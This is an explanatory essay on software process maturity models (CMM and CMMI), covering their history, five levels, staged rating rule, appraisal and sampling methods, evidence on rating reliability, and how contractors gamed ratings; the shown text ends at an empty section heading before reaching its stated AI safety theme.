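# Process maturity models from software engineering and their lessons for AI safety assurance

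## What a process maturity model is and how its levels are built

A process maturity model is a scale for rating how well an organisation defines, follows, measures and improves its way of working. An appraiser compares a company's practices with the descriptions in the model and reports a grade, usually a single number from 1 to 5. The best-known examples are the Capability Maturity Model for software (CMM), first published in 1991, and its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). Both are used to grade the organisation that builds a product rather than the product itself.

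Process maturity models grew out of the US Department of Defense's difficulty in choosing software contractors. In the 1980s the department depended on contractors who often delivered late and far over budget, and it had no sound way to tell a capable bidder from a weak one before awarding the work. In November 1986, at the federal government's request, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that the department sponsors at Carnegie Mellon University, began work with help from the MITRE Corporation on a method for assessing contractors. The SEI concluded that two decades of new tools and methods had disappointed because organisations could not manage the process in which people used them (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993, *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*).

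### From a quality grid to CMMI 3.0

The ideas behind process maturity models came from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart set out the principles of statistical quality control in the 1930s, and W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran developed them. Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free* arranged the adoption of quality practices into a grid of five stages. At IBM, Ron Radice and colleagues, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted Crosby's grid to software. Humphrey brought the result to the SEI in 1986 and added the idea of maturity levels.

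*Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, June 1987) set out the framework. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, September 1987) gave buyers a way to apply it, and the SEI issued a questionnaire for the purpose. Too many users mistook the questionnaire for the model, so the SEI wrote the model out at length. It published version 1.0 in August 1991 as *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1991). About 200 software professionals discussed it at a workshop in April 1992, and version 1.1 came out in February 1993.

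Curtis, who helped write the model, recalled in *A Mature View of the CMM* that nobody originally devised it to evaluate bidders. By his account, Humphrey started from the differences between good and bad projects inside IBM, and the framework found a second use when the Air Force asked for a way to judge contractors. The 1993 report, which also carries Curtis's name, traces the SEI's work to the government's request. The two accounts can both be true, since the idea was older than the commission. Ever since, companies have been able to use the model privately to find their own weaknesses, and customers have been able to use it to choose suppliers. A company has much less reason to volunteer its weaknesses when a customer is assessing it.

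During the 1990s the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and others produced further models for systems engineering, software acquisition, product development and the management of people. The CMMI project merged three of them, including a draft of CMM version 2, and released the first combined model in 2000. The SEI's *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* (CMMI-DEV 1.3) came out in 2010 alongside models for acquisition and services. Carnegie Mellon moved the work to a new CMMI Institute by early 2013, and ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, bought the institute in 2016. Version 2.0 (2018) combined the development, acquisition and services models and renamed process areas "practice areas". Version 3.0 came out in April 2023. ISACA offers the current text only by subscription, while CMM 1.1 and CMMI-DEV 1.3 remain free to read.

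### The five levels

Each level above the first consists of process areas, such as project planning or configuration management. A process area is a group of related practices that an appraiser rates together. Each process area has goals, and each goal has practices that normally achieve it. In CMMI-DEV 1.3, only the goals are compulsory, so an organisation may replace a listed practice with an acceptable alternative.

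Level 1, Initial, has no process areas, so it has no entry requirement. People improvise, and in a crisis they drop their planned procedures and go back to coding and testing. Capable people often manage to deliver products that work, though late and over budget, but the organization can't repeat that success once they leave.

At level 2 (Repeatable in CMM, Managed in CMMI), each project is under basic management control. Managers base their schedules on the results of earlier projects, track cost and progress against the plan, control changes to requirements and files, and check that the team follows its own procedures. Processes may still differ quite a lot between projects in the same company.

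At level 3, Defined, the company writes down one standard process that covers engineering as well as management, and each project tailors it under set guidelines. A standing group maintains the process, and staff learn it through a training programme. At level 2, senior managers could see a project's state only at milestones, but now they can see into the tasks between them.

At level 4 (Managed in CMM, Quantitatively Managed in CMMI), the organisation sets numerical goals for quality and performance, measures selected activities in the same way across projects, and uses statistics to separate meaningful deviations from random variation. At level 5 (Optimizing), it uses those data to change the process itself. Staff trace defects to their causes, try out new tools on a small scale, measure the effect, and spread what works. Practitioners call levels 4 and 5 "high maturity". The label "Managed"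 can cause confusion because it refers to level 4 in CMM but level 2 in CMMI.

CMM 1.1 spreads 18 process areas over the levels, and CMMI-DEV 1.3 spreads 22.

| Level | CMM 1.1 (1993) | CMMI-DEV 1.3 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Requirements management; project planning; project tracking and oversight; subcontract management; quality assurance; configuration management | Requirements management; project planning; project monitoring and control; supplier agreement management; process and product quality assurance; configuration management; measurement and analysis |
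| 3 | Training program; peer reviews; organization process focus; organization process definition; software product engineering; integrated software management; intergroup coordination | Organizational process focus; organizational process definition; organizational training; integrated project management; requirements development; technical solution; product integration; verification; validation; risk management; decision analysis and resolution |
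| 4 | Quantitative process management; software quality management | Organizational process performance; quantitative project management |
| 5 | Defect prevention; technology change management; process change management | Causal analysis and resolution; organizational performance management |

Level 3 is the first level that covers design and testing. Every organisation that ships software does some of both, but a level 2 rating is based on management practices and does not measure how well the company verifies what it builds.

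Peer review, in which colleagues read code or a design to find defects before testing starts, shows how a practice changes from one level to the next. At level 1, a conscientious team leader may hold reviews because she believes in them. When the customer sets an earlier deadline, the reviews stop; Curtis lists them among the first things a project drops under an absurdly short schedule. Level 2 gives managers the means to make promises they can keep, so a team that reviews its work is more likely to continue, though level 2 doesn't require reviews and each team does them in its own way.

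At level 3, CMM 1.1 includes peer review as a process area, whose goals are to plan the reviews and to find and remove defects. CMMI-DEV 1.3 puts peer review under verification. The company now trains its reviewers and has them count defects in the same way, which makes level 4 possible. In an invented example, reviews of similar pieces of code find 16 defects on average. If the counts vary as counts of independent random events do, their standard deviation is the square root of 16, or 4. The customary control limits, three standard deviations either side of the average, are then 4 and 28. A review that finds 11 defects needs no explanation, but if a review finds only 2, the manager checks whether the code is unusually clean or the reviewers hurried.

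At level 5 the company tries to lower the average itself from 16. Its analysts trace many of the defects to ambiguous descriptions of how components connect, so they rewrite the design template. The average falls to 9, with new limits of 0 and 18. They still need later test results to confirm that the code improved, because less careful reviewing would also lower the average. If each team had kept its own style of review, the company could not have interpreted either the alarm at 2 or the fall to 9.

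### The staged rule and the capability profile

CMM 1.1 assigns each process area to a maturity level from 2 to 5. An organisation satisfies a process area when it achieves all of that area's goals. Its maturity level is the highest level for which it satisfies every process area at that level and all lower levels. If it fails any level 2 process area, it is at level 1.

CMMI-DEV 1.3 reaches the same kind of grade by way of capability levels, which grade one process area at a time:

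- Capability level 0, Incomplete: the organisation misses at least one of the area's specific goals.
- Capability level 1, Performed: the necessary work gets done.
- Capability level 2, Managed: a policy, a plan, resources, trained people and regular checks stand behind the work.
- Capability level 3, Defined: projects tailor the work from a standard that the whole organisation shares.

To reach maturity level 2, a company needs a capability level of at least 2 in every process area assigned to that level. To reach maturity level 3, 4 or 5, it needs capability level 3 in every area assigned to that maturity level and to the lower ones, starting from level 2. A company moving from maturity level 2 to 3 must therefore bring eleven new areas to capability level 3 and raise any of the seven old ones that are still at capability level 2.

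The rule does not average capability levels across process areas. A firm could reach capability level 3 in 21 of the 22 areas, including all the statistical work of high maturity, and still be at maturity level 1. This would happen if its buyers handled suppliers competently but had no policy, plan or monitoring behind them, because supplier agreement management, which belongs to P(2), would then be at capability level 1. A rival with capability level 2 in the seven areas of P(2) and nothing in the other fifteen would be at maturity level 2, even though its capability levels add up to only 14 out of a possible 66, compared with 64 for the first firm. If the first firm's weak area were instead risk management, which belongs to maturity level 3, it would also be at maturity level 2.

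This severity is partly justified because some process areas depend on others. To reach capability level 2 in any area, an organisation must control the documents and files that the work produces. That requires configuration management, the discipline of knowing which version of each item is current and who may change it. The Software Engineering Institute warns that a practice can be much less effective when the process area it depends on is missing. A firm with no configuration management would therefore probably not deserve its high marks elsewhere, and rating it at level 1 reflects a real weakness. Poor management of supplier agreements would affect other areas much less, at least in a company that buys in little, but under the rule it lowers the rating just as far.

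The alternative is to report a capability profile, which lists the capability level of each process area. An organisation draws up a target profile for the areas that matter to its business, then plots its achievement profile against it. The profile keeps every rating, so the firm with 64 points would show 21 full bars and one short one. With four possible levels in each of 22 areas, there are 4^22 possible profiles, about 17.6 trillion, which the maturity scale reduces to five levels. The SEI published a conversion from profile to maturity level, called equivalent staging, but there is no conversion from maturity level back to profile.

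The single number remained in use because customers wanted to compare suppliers, and two profiles can be compared well only when both organisations chose the same areas. Curtis reported, however, that the SEI trained the people who evaluated contractors to weigh each bidder's strengths and weaknesses and not to score levels at all. Garcia (2006) was more resigned in *CMMI*, an SEI slide presentation: "If a rating *can* be assigned, it *will* be assigned."

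### Stability, then measurement, then improvement

The order of the levels rests on the theory that a team cannot usefully measure a process that changes every time, and that without measurement nobody can tell whether a change to the process helped. Curtis compares the software team to a beginner at golf, whose instructor has nothing to correct if every swing is different. The beginner must first develop a repeatable swing, even if it is ugly.

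The statistical version goes back to Shewhart and separates two kinds of cause for variation in results. Special causes are unusual disturbances, such as a key engineer's illness or a corrupted file. Common causes are part of the process itself and produce a steady level of error and rework, however carefully people follow it. At level 4 the organisation detects special causes and deals with them one by one, which keeps results within known limits. At level 5 it also works to reduce the common causes, which shifts those limits.

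Paulk and colleagues use this theory to explain why practices adopted by skipping a level fail under stress, when people need them most. A company that installs a standard engineering process (level 3) before its managers can plan (level 2) will abandon the process at the first impossible deadline. A company that collects detailed measurements (level 4) before its projects share definitions (level 3) cannot compare the results. A company that experiments with improvements (level 5) before it has reduced variation in its process (level 4) cannot tell the effect of a change from noise, and the argument over what to adopt can become bitter and dogmatic.

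A company can adopt practices from higher levels early, but it cannot skip a level in its rating. The SEI usually advised companies at level 1 to set up a process improvement group, which is a level 3 feature, on their way to level 2. Paulk and colleagues expected the move from level 1 to level 2 to take several years, and each later step to take about two.

They predicted that as companies moved up the levels, projects would finish closer to their targets on average, results would vary less around those targets, and the targets themselves would improve, with lower cost, shorter schedules and fewer defects. The curves they drew to illustrate this were schematic and used no project data, so whether real companies follow them is an empirical question. They called levels 4 and 5 "relatively unknown territory" for software, with too few examples to generalise from, and said that the SEI had defined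 both levels largely by analogy with other industries. The analogy is loose because a factory makes the same part thousands of times, whereas a software team designs something new on each project. Defect counts from different designs are therefore not repeated measurements of one thing, as the diameters of a thousand bolts are.

### Bach's objection and Curtis's reply

James Bach, then a process specialist at the software company Borland, made the best-known criticism of the theory. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994) argued that the model had no formal theoretical basis. He said it rested on the experience of very knowledgeable people, so a rival model from other knowledgeable people would be equally credible. He also thought practices were assigned to levels arbitrarily. Training is at level 3, though he argued that disorganised companies need it most. Defect prevention is at level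 5, though Borland already reviewed each project afterwards to learn from its mistakes, and by his account most commercial software firms like Borland would rate at level 1.

Bach's second complaint was that the model assumed a defined process could make individual excellence less important. He doubted that any process could. He pointed out that a written procedure for playing consistently good chess exists, but only a computer can use it, and that software problems are at least as hard as chess. He thought the successful firms of Silicon Valley, including Microsoft and Borland, relied on skilled people who took the initiative to solve ambiguous problems. The CMM called this heroism and treated it as a symptom of immaturity.

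Curtis answered the first charge by citing the golf swing and the model's lineage from Deming, Juran and Crosby. He called the question of whether this amounted to a theory an entertaining academic debate, and pointed instead to companies that had improved. He granted that a controlled experiment would be better, but joked that few companies had volunteered for the control group. His argument from results does not answer Bach's point that the same success stories would fit many other models.

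He wrote that the model's practices deal with coordination because projects full of talented staff still fail when their work does not fit together. A company that relies on heroes can repeat a success only by assigning the same hero, and there are too few heroes for every project. He quoted Humphrey's statement that "attracting the best people is vital", and noted that Bach admitted he had not studied the detailed practices. He thought the successful personal computer firms Bach was looking at were the few survivors of a market in which most companies had failed, and that even the survivors missed deadlines and shipped defects.

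Bach and Curtis also drew opposite conclusions from IBM's serious trouble on the Advanced Automation project for the Federal Aviation Administration. Bach had heard from a member of a government audit team that IBM scored high on maturity, and he took the failure as evidence against the model. Curtis replied that IBM officials had blamed the trouble on bypassing many of their standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. His explanation defends the theory but makes the rating look less useful. Level 2 is supposed to ensure that a company follows its process under pressure. If a highly rated company stopped doing so when a customer pushed, that customer could not have learned what it most needed to know from the rating. IBM's score is hearsay, so the case can't support much more than this.

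Bach was partly right. The levels have a sound statistical theory at their core, which is that nobody can detect an improvement against an unstable baseline. This explains why shared definitions must come before comparable measurements, and comparable measurements before controlled improvement, but not why training or risk management belongs at level 3 rather than level 2. Those placements reflect the judgement of experienced people, and the SEI revised such placements when it moved from CMM to CMMI, making measurement a separate process area at level 2 and reducing peer review to part of another area. Under the staged rule, each placement determines which companies pass, so a company can lose a level because of a boundary that a committee might have drawn elsewhere.

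The two sides disagreed less about skill than their tone suggests. Curtis conceded that the CMM lacked many of the practices a company needs to attract and keep talented staff, and the SEI was building a separate model for that purpose. Paulk and colleagues had already placed hiring and motivating competent people, and expertise in the application, outside the CMM's scope, though they called these crucial to a project's success. A maturity level therefore does not directly show whether engineers are skilled or understand the kind of product they are building, such as aircraft or pacemakers. Garcia told a military audience twelve years later that customers sought out high maturity organisations for their lower process risk, but lower process risk does not necessarily mean lower risk overall.

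## How an appraisal turns evidence into a level

To award a maturity level, a trained team appraises the company using its documents and interviews with its staff. For CMMI 1.x, the main formal method was SCAMPI A (Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement, Class A), the most rigorous of three classes of appraisal and the only one that could produce a rating. The Software Engineering Institute (2001) set out the steps in version 1.1. The steps stayed the same in later versions, but the rules on sampling and evidence changed.

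One such appraisal took place in August 2011 in Santa Ana, California, where Deloitte Consulting was building a case management system for the state's trial courts. The system had grown to about six million lines of code, and serious quality problems had delayed it by about a year. Before the first three courts began using it, the state's Administrative Office of the Courts wanted to know whether Deloitte had followed suitable development processes. The office brought in outside appraisers. Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011) sets out the scope they agreed, the weaknesses they found and the ratings they gave.

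### The sponsor and the team

Every appraisal has a sponsor, who commissions it, settles its scope with the lead appraiser and receives the results. The sponsor also decides whether the team should award a maturity level. Drawing on more than 70 appraisals he had conducted, Waina (2003) wrote in *What is an appraisal and why do I need one?* that the scope depends mostly on what the sponsor wants to find out and will pay, and how much disruption the organisation can bear. In California the sponsor was the customer, but more often it is a senior manager of the appraised company.

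Until 2001 the SEI had separate methods for companies examining themselves and for buyers examining bidders. In an assessment, a company examined itself in order to improve. Its own employees could sit on the team, and its senior manager kept the findings and decided what to do about them. In a Software Capability Evaluation, a buyer sent a team to a bidder's offices to judge the risk of giving that bidder a contract. Buyers tried to send the same team to every bidder, so that differences between teams would not decide the award.

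SCAMPI merged the two methods into one procedure, although planning and reporting could still vary with the purpose. The purposes became easy to confuse. For example, the California courts commissioned their appraisal to check on a supplier, but the report lists the appraisal's purpose as internal process improvement.

Waina advised that company employees on the appraisal team should not manage or work on the projects under review, though a lead appraiser could relax this rule. He also pointed out that no official body certified CMMI levels. He thought a company should claim at most that a particular team had given it a particular rating under certain conditions.

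### Which projects the team examines

The organisational unit is the part of the company that the rating covers. It can be the whole company, a division or, as in Santa Ana, a single project. If the unit has many projects, the team examines only a sample. Under version 1.1, two projects were usually enough. Version 1.2 required three examples of each project-level practice from any unit with more than three projects, and a great many companies then supplied exactly three projects.

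Version 1.3 replaced this with a formula, which Campo (2012), in *How Many Sampling Factors Does It Take…?*, explained to other practitioners. The sponsor and lead appraiser first identify whatever makes people in the unit work differently, such as location, customer or type of work. Projects that share the same combination of these factors form a subgroup. The smallest number of projects that the team may take from a subgroup is

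number of subgroups × projects in the subgroup ÷ projects in the whole unit,

rounded to the nearest whole number but never below one. Campo's invented company has 149 projects in five subgroups of 4, 49, 5, 16 and 75. The formula gives 0.13, 1.64, 0.17, 0.54 and 2.52, so the team takes one, two, one, one and three projects. That makes eight in all, or about 5% of the company's work.

Before rounding, these minimums always add up to the number of subgroups. The sample therefore grows with the variety the sponsor and lead appraiser recognise among projects, but hardly at all with the size of the unit. If a unit has 500 projects that all work alike, they form one subgroup, and the appraisal could sample just one of them. In the published records Campo examined, 70% of appraisals sampled four projects or fewer, and he found no statistically significant link between unit size and sample size.

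The team examines some sampled projects only in part. In each subgroup, one project must supply both documents and interview statements for every process area that the subgroup's projects carry out, but another may supply evidence on just one area. Central groups, such as a training department, give evidence on behalf of all projects. A company that wants a maturity level cannot declare any process area irrelevant to its work except the one covering supplier agreements. But the CMMI Institute found that more and more lead appraisers were in effect allowing this because they had misread the coverage rules.

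### From documents and interviews to a rating

The company normally prepares the evidence before the team arrives, matching its documents to each practice in the model. The team then checks whether the evidence is adequate, which is much quicker than searching for it. The company therefore makes the first selection of what the appraisers see. The Software Engineering Institute estimated about three months for a whole appraisal, including planning. Most participants spent only one to three hours each. In Santa Ana, four appraisers spent five working days on site.

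Versions 1.1 and 1.2 recognised three types of evidence. A direct artefact is what a practice exists to produce, such as a project plan. An indirect artefact is a by-product, such as the minutes of the meeting where staff drew up the plan. An affirmation is a statement from someone involved in the work, usually in an interview. Interviews are compulsory because documents may not reflect what people do. Version 1.3 dropped the distinction between direct and indirect artefacts, and made clear that a document written after the examination began could not be the only one supporting a practice.

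For each project, the appraisers give every practice one of four ratings. The California report states the rules:

- Fully implemented: an adequate direct artefact exists, an indirect artefact or affirmation confirms it, and the team notes no weakness.
- Largely implemented: the evidence is the same, but the team notes at least one weakness.
- Partially implemented: the direct artefact is missing or inadequate, though other evidence suggests that staff do some of the work. The same rating applies if the direct artefact is adequate but nothing else supports it. In both cases the team notes a weakness.
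- Not implemented: the direct artefact is missing or inadequate, and no other evidence supports the practice.

A separate mark, "not yet", covers projects that have not reached the stage at which they would use the practice.

The whole team then combines the project ratings into one rating for the unit. If every project is rated "fully implemented", the unit is too, and a mixture of "fully" and "largely" gives "largely". When the mixture includes lower ratings, the team must reach a consensus based on the mix, the reasons for it and how serious the weaknesses are. A goal is satisfied if the unit rates "fully" or "largely" on every practice under it and the remaining weaknesses do not add up to a serious failure. The team then applies the staged rule to the goal results to rate the process areas and determine the maturity level.

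Before the ratings become final, staff see the preliminary findings and can correct them or offer more evidence. Sponsors can also change which ratings they want at this point. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Many Ways Can SCAMPI Be Cooked?* (2008) describes a sponsor who asked for capability levels, which the original plan had left out, only after learning how the practices had been rated.

In Santa Ana the team rated 336 practices across 17 process areas. It found 255 fully implemented, 27 largely implemented, 54 partially implemented and none unimplemented. Deloitte's project therefore passed 84% of the practices but still missed level 3. Much of the problem was in three practices that recur in every process area: monitoring the process, checking that people follow it and collecting lessons from it. For example, the project had set thresholds for its measurements but did not use them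 to trigger corrective action, and nobody had audited its risk management for several years. The appraisers expected that fixing these recurring weaknesses would bring the number of satisfied process areas to 12 out of 17, which would still be too few for level 3.

### The same work at level 2 and level 3

A hypothetical company shows how much the level depends on the boundary and the sample. Of its 40 projects, 32 develop new software and 8 maintain old software, forming two subgroups. The formula gives 2 × 32 ÷ 40 = 1.6 for new development and 2 × 8 ÷ 40 = 0.4 for maintenance, so the team examines two development projects, A and B, and one maintenance project, C.

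The company wants level 3. It satisfies every goal up to that level except possibly the peer review goal in the verification process area, which has three practices.

| Practice | Project A (new) | Project B (new) | Project C (maintenance) | Whole unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for peer reviews | Fully | Fully | Partially | Partially |
| Conduct peer reviews | Fully | Largely | Partially | Partially |
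| Analyse peer review data | Largely | Fully | Partially | Partially |

On project C, colleagues review each other's code when they have time and keep few records. The appraisal team regards this as a serious weakness and rates the unit "partially" on all three practices. The goal therefore fails, which means verification fails too, and the company is rated at level 2.

Suppose the sponsor had defined the unit as "new software development" instead. Its 32 projects form a single subgroup, and the formula requires the team to examine only one. Even if the team examines both A and B, it rates every practice "fully" or "largely", and the unit reaches level 3 although nobody in the company has changed how they work. The rating is accurate for new development, but a customer who overlooks the description of the unit might hire the maintenance staff because of it.

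The choice of sample can have the same effect even if the boundary doesn't change. Suppose three of the eight maintenance projects hold proper reviews and the other five resemble C. A company that chooses its own sample can submit one of the three good projects and reach level 3. If someone draws the project at random, the chance of level 3 is 3 in 8. If they draw two maintenance projects, and one bad project is enough to fail the unit, the chance falls to 3/8 × 2/7, or about 11%.

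That last condition depends on the team's judgement. More lenient appraisers could treat one weak project out of three as minor, rate the unit "largely" on each practice and award level 3 on the same evidence. Appraisers can honestly reach different levels in this way, although some firms deliberately exploited these choices, and the SEI tightened the rules in 2006.

Setting the boundary of an appraisal remains a practical problem. The CMMI Institute's *Ensuring Accuracy in Organizational Scoping* reports that a growing number of appraisals needed corrections to the stated unit or to the number of people and projects. ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) advises buyers to confirm that the appraised part of a supplier is the part that will do the work.

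### What gets published, and the current method

Under SCAMPI A, the lead appraiser sent the appraisal record to the SEI. The SEI kept individual results confidential and published summaries for the industry twice a year. Companies could also list their ratings on a public website. A listing under version 1.3 gave the organisational unit, the share of its people and projects in the sample, the subgroups and an expiry date three years after the appraisal. Some listings contradicted the method's rules. Campo counted 11 appraisals in which at least one subgroup had no project in the sample. According to ISACA, publication is still optional. A company that misses its target has little reason to publish, so the public list cannot show how often companies fail.

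CMMI 2.0 replaced SCAMPI with a new method in 2018. Teams still rate practices from artefacts and affirmations, but the ratings now run from "fully met" to "not met". Goals have gone, and each practice area sorts its practices by level instead. The CMMI Institute's *Appraisals* page lists four types of appraisal:

- A benchmark appraisal is the full formal examination against a chosen level, and its rating lasts three years.
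- A sustainment appraisal is a smaller check that a rated organisation still works as it did. It extends the rating by two years.
- An evaluation appraisal is more flexible, involves fewer activities and gives no official rating. The CMMI Institute recommends it as a first step. Despite the name, it has no special connection with the buyers' evaluations of the 1990s.
- An action plan reappraisal gives a second chance to a company that narrowly misses its level. If it failed on fewer than 5% of practices and can correct them within 120 days, the team may re-examine those practices alone. Under SCAMPI A, the company had to repeat the whole appraisal.

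The new method also changed who picks the sample. The lead appraiser records, for each project and practice area, whether the project does that work, has not started it or never will. The CMMI Institute's *Scoping an Organizational Unit for Sampling* (2020) explains that a pairing of project and practice area is eligible if the project already performs at least one of the area's practices. The institute's software then draws a random sample from the eligible pairings. The invented company could no longer offer its best maintenance project, though its sponsor could still leave maintenance out of the unit.

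The CMMI Institute's *Sampled Project and Organizational Support Function Characterizations* now also requires lead appraisers to submit the practice ratings for every sampled project. The institute can then see how a team combined mixed project ratings into a rating for the unit, the step where a lenient team has the most discretion.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

For many process areas, the California appraisers recorded that a similarly experienced team would very likely find the same issues. No second team tested this, and there is little research on the question. The largest study, Jung and Goldenson's *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (2002), used 676 CMM assessments that lead assessors had reported to the SEI between January 2000 and April 2002. All were done for internal improvement rather than as buyers' evaluations. They covered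 2,860 projects, an average of just over four each.

Jung and Goldenson measured internal consistency, the extent to which process areas that should reflect the same underlying quality pass and fail together. Their statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is normally between 0 and 1. Its simplest form is Nr ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of process areas and r is the average correlation between them. The usual minimum for important decisions is 0.9. With five process areas, an alpha of 0.95 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.79.

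| Organisations | Areas assessed | Alpha, level 2 areas | Alpha, level 3 areas | Alpha, higher areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 676 | Level 2 or beyond | 0.95 | – | – |
| 408 | Level 3 or beyond | 0.94 | 0.96 | – |
| 156 | Level 4 or beyond | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 78 | Through level 5 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.97 |

These figures look better than they are. In each of the two smallest groups, only one organisation was at level 1, so the perfect score means only that this organisation failed all five level 2 areas. Jung and Goldenson credited the high values to trained assessors, a standard procedure and a well-understood model. But a company that wants level 2 has to work on all the level 2 areas together, and it usually waits until it is ready before paying for an appraisal, so its ratings would rise together even if the areas had little else in common. A lenient appraisal team would also raise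 alpha by pushing all of a company's ratings up.

The same doubt applies to the groupings they found. The level 2 areas formed one cluster, the level 3 areas another, and levels 4 and 5 together a third. This seems to answer Bach's complaint that the model assigned practices to levels arbitrarily, but earlier surveys had produced clusters that cut across the levels. In data from 50 organisations, peer review and training (level 3) grouped with project planning and quality assurance (level 2). The pattern in the formal assessments may therefore reflect companies following the published order. The 676 organisations were also not a random sample, and Jung and Goldenson warned against generalising from them.

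Agreement between assessors is a more direct test. El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, summarised trials of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard whose ratings of individual processes resemble capability levels. Researchers split each assessment team into groups that rated the same processes independently, then measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. For example, if two groups agreed on 38.4% of ratings and chance alone would give 27.3%, kappa would be (0.384 − 0.273) ÷ (1 − 0.273), or about 0.15.

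The median kappa in the real trials was 0.62. A quarter of the processes scored 0.44 or less, and a quarter scored above 0.78. On a scale used in medical research to rate agreement between doctors' diagnoses, values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, so agreement in most of these assessments was respectable. But the groups had attended the same interviews and read the same documents, so the trials tested only whether assessors judge the same evidence alike. They did not measure error from choosing different projects or talking to different people.

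Buyers' evaluations had already suggested that this second kind of error mattered. Card, a software measurement specialist, reported inconsistent results when different teams evaluated the same organisation. Defenders of the method replied that the teams had often examined different parts of the organisation or interviewed different people. That may well excuse the assessors, but it does little to help a buyer, who sees only the resulting level.

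For CMMI itself, Jung and Goldenson mention one pilot appraisal at level 5 in which two teams worked in parallel. The teams differed on 5 of 79 goals, all because of new wording in the model. This is close agreement, but two teams examining a strong company would agree on most goals because both would pass nearly everything. Under the staged rule, a disagreement over a single goal can also change the level.

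El Emam and Goldenson report a survey in which 24 of 26 experienced assessors said that the lead assessor's competence had a high influence on reliability. Only 3 said the same about whether assessors came from inside or outside the company. Yet in some of the agreement trials, one of these groups consistently gave higher ratings than the other, so assessors may underestimate this bias.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the ratings are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. El Emam and Goldenson compare the problem to a fuel gauge that always reads five litres too high, so that repeated readings agree but are all wrong. A maturity level is useful to a customer only if the practices in the model improve results and the rating reflects how well people carry them out. Two teams could agree that the invented company's developers plan, hold and record their peer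 reviews, even if those reviews miss most of the serious defects. To check whether the ratings are valid, someone would have to compare them with the defects, costs and delivery dates of the finished software.

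## How ratings were gamed and what was changed in response

Gaming a maturity rating means raising it without improving the way people work. A company that uses the model privately has little reason to do this, since it would fool only itself. That changed when customers began asking for levels. In 1999 Jacques Gansler, the Defense Department's head of acquisition, made level 3 or its equivalent the department's goal for contractors on its largest programmes, according to the CMMI Institute. A contractor at level 2 could now lose work even if its software was good, and it could prepare for an appraisal in months rather than the years that real reform took.

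### Warnings from 1991 to 2004

Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan criticised the SEI's evaluations of bidders as early as 1991. Their 2009 retrospective, *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, noted that the original method derived a company's level from 85 yes/no questions, "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could shut a company out of federal contracts. The method was also easy to game, because the SEI had published the questionnaire and any bidder could see which answers it needed.

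*Comments on "A Critical Look"* (Humphrey and Curtis, 1991) replied that the criticism rested on a serious mistake, since the SEI told its evaluators not to base contract awards on the grade. That was a fair defence of the SEI's instructions, but buyers still asked for the grade. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) recalled that the US Department of Defense had helped create the SEI after making costly misjudgements about contractors. If contractors could manipulate the evaluations, the department would again risk misjudging them.

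By then, American and European companies were sending programming work abroad and using levels to choose suppliers they had never met. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an article in the magazine *CIO*, reported that some outsourcing firms exaggerated their levels and others lied about them. V. Srinivasan, who ran an Indian software company that claimed level 5, told Koch that "not even 10 percent of customers" asked for proof (reproduced in Technoflak, *Capability Maturity Model Appraisals*, 2004). The article also contained allegations of bribery.

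In Technoflak's *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO* (2004), Presson, a practitioner, doubted that a company producing garbage could sustain true level 5 work, because it is hard and expensive. He put much of the blame on customers who demanded a level without understanding it. He may well have been right about companies that had really reached level 5, but Koch was complaining about companies that only claimed to have.

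### The Defense Department's inquiry

The best evidence of a wider problem came from the model's own sponsors. In September 2005 a workshop held by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body for defence contractors, drew up a first list of problems with using CMMI in buying. A government team checked and extended the list in spring 2006. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors contractors' work for the department, then formally requested data, which confirmed that the ratings contractors claimed did not match the performance the government observed.

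*Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite*, by Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, described the inquiry in the department's magazine *Defense AT&L* in July 2007. It admitted that suppliers worked at lower levels than they had achieved in appraisals. The admission is more credible because Schaeffer headed systems and software engineering in the office that co-sponsored CMMI, so he and his colleagues had good reason to protect the model. But the article gave no figures from the data request, not even the number of contractors it covered, so the mismatch could have affected a handful of firms or most of them. Some highly rated firms may also have struggled because their programmes were unusually hard.

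They also criticised the buyers. Programme offices wrote levels into their requests for bids, although no department policy required a particular level and Gansler had only set a goal. Many of these offices did not understand what a level covered. The final list of ten problems included poor training for buyers. Not all of the problems were deliberate gaming, because a company can also earn a rating honestly and then let its habits slip. The repairs came in version 1.2 of CMMI. The department directed the work together with the contractors' trade association, which therefore helped decide how strict the new rules would be.

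### Documents written for the appraiser

An appraisal team looks for documents that support each practice, so a company that lacks a document can write it shortly before the team arrives. In *Appraisals and CMMI Gotchas*, a training talk, the consultant Sakry (2008) warned companies against this. She said people wasted a great deal of time chasing evidence as the date approached. One of her examples was an e-mail announcing "We assigned this to Fred", although an ordinary schedule with names on it would have shown who was responsible. Another was a company that had set itself 34 measurement objectives and 82 core metrics.

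Companies also rehearsed the appraisal interviews, using mock interviews in which staff practised CMMI terms and rote answers. Sakry objected mainly to the wasted time, but rehearsal also makes it harder for appraisers to detect paperwork that nobody uses, because interviews are their main check on the documents. None of the version 1.2 repairs that Schaeffer and colleagues listed addressed rehearsed interviews or unused paperwork. Version 1.3 later stopped appraisers from relying solely on a document written after the examination had begun, but a company could still write one the week before.

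### Narrow units and chosen projects

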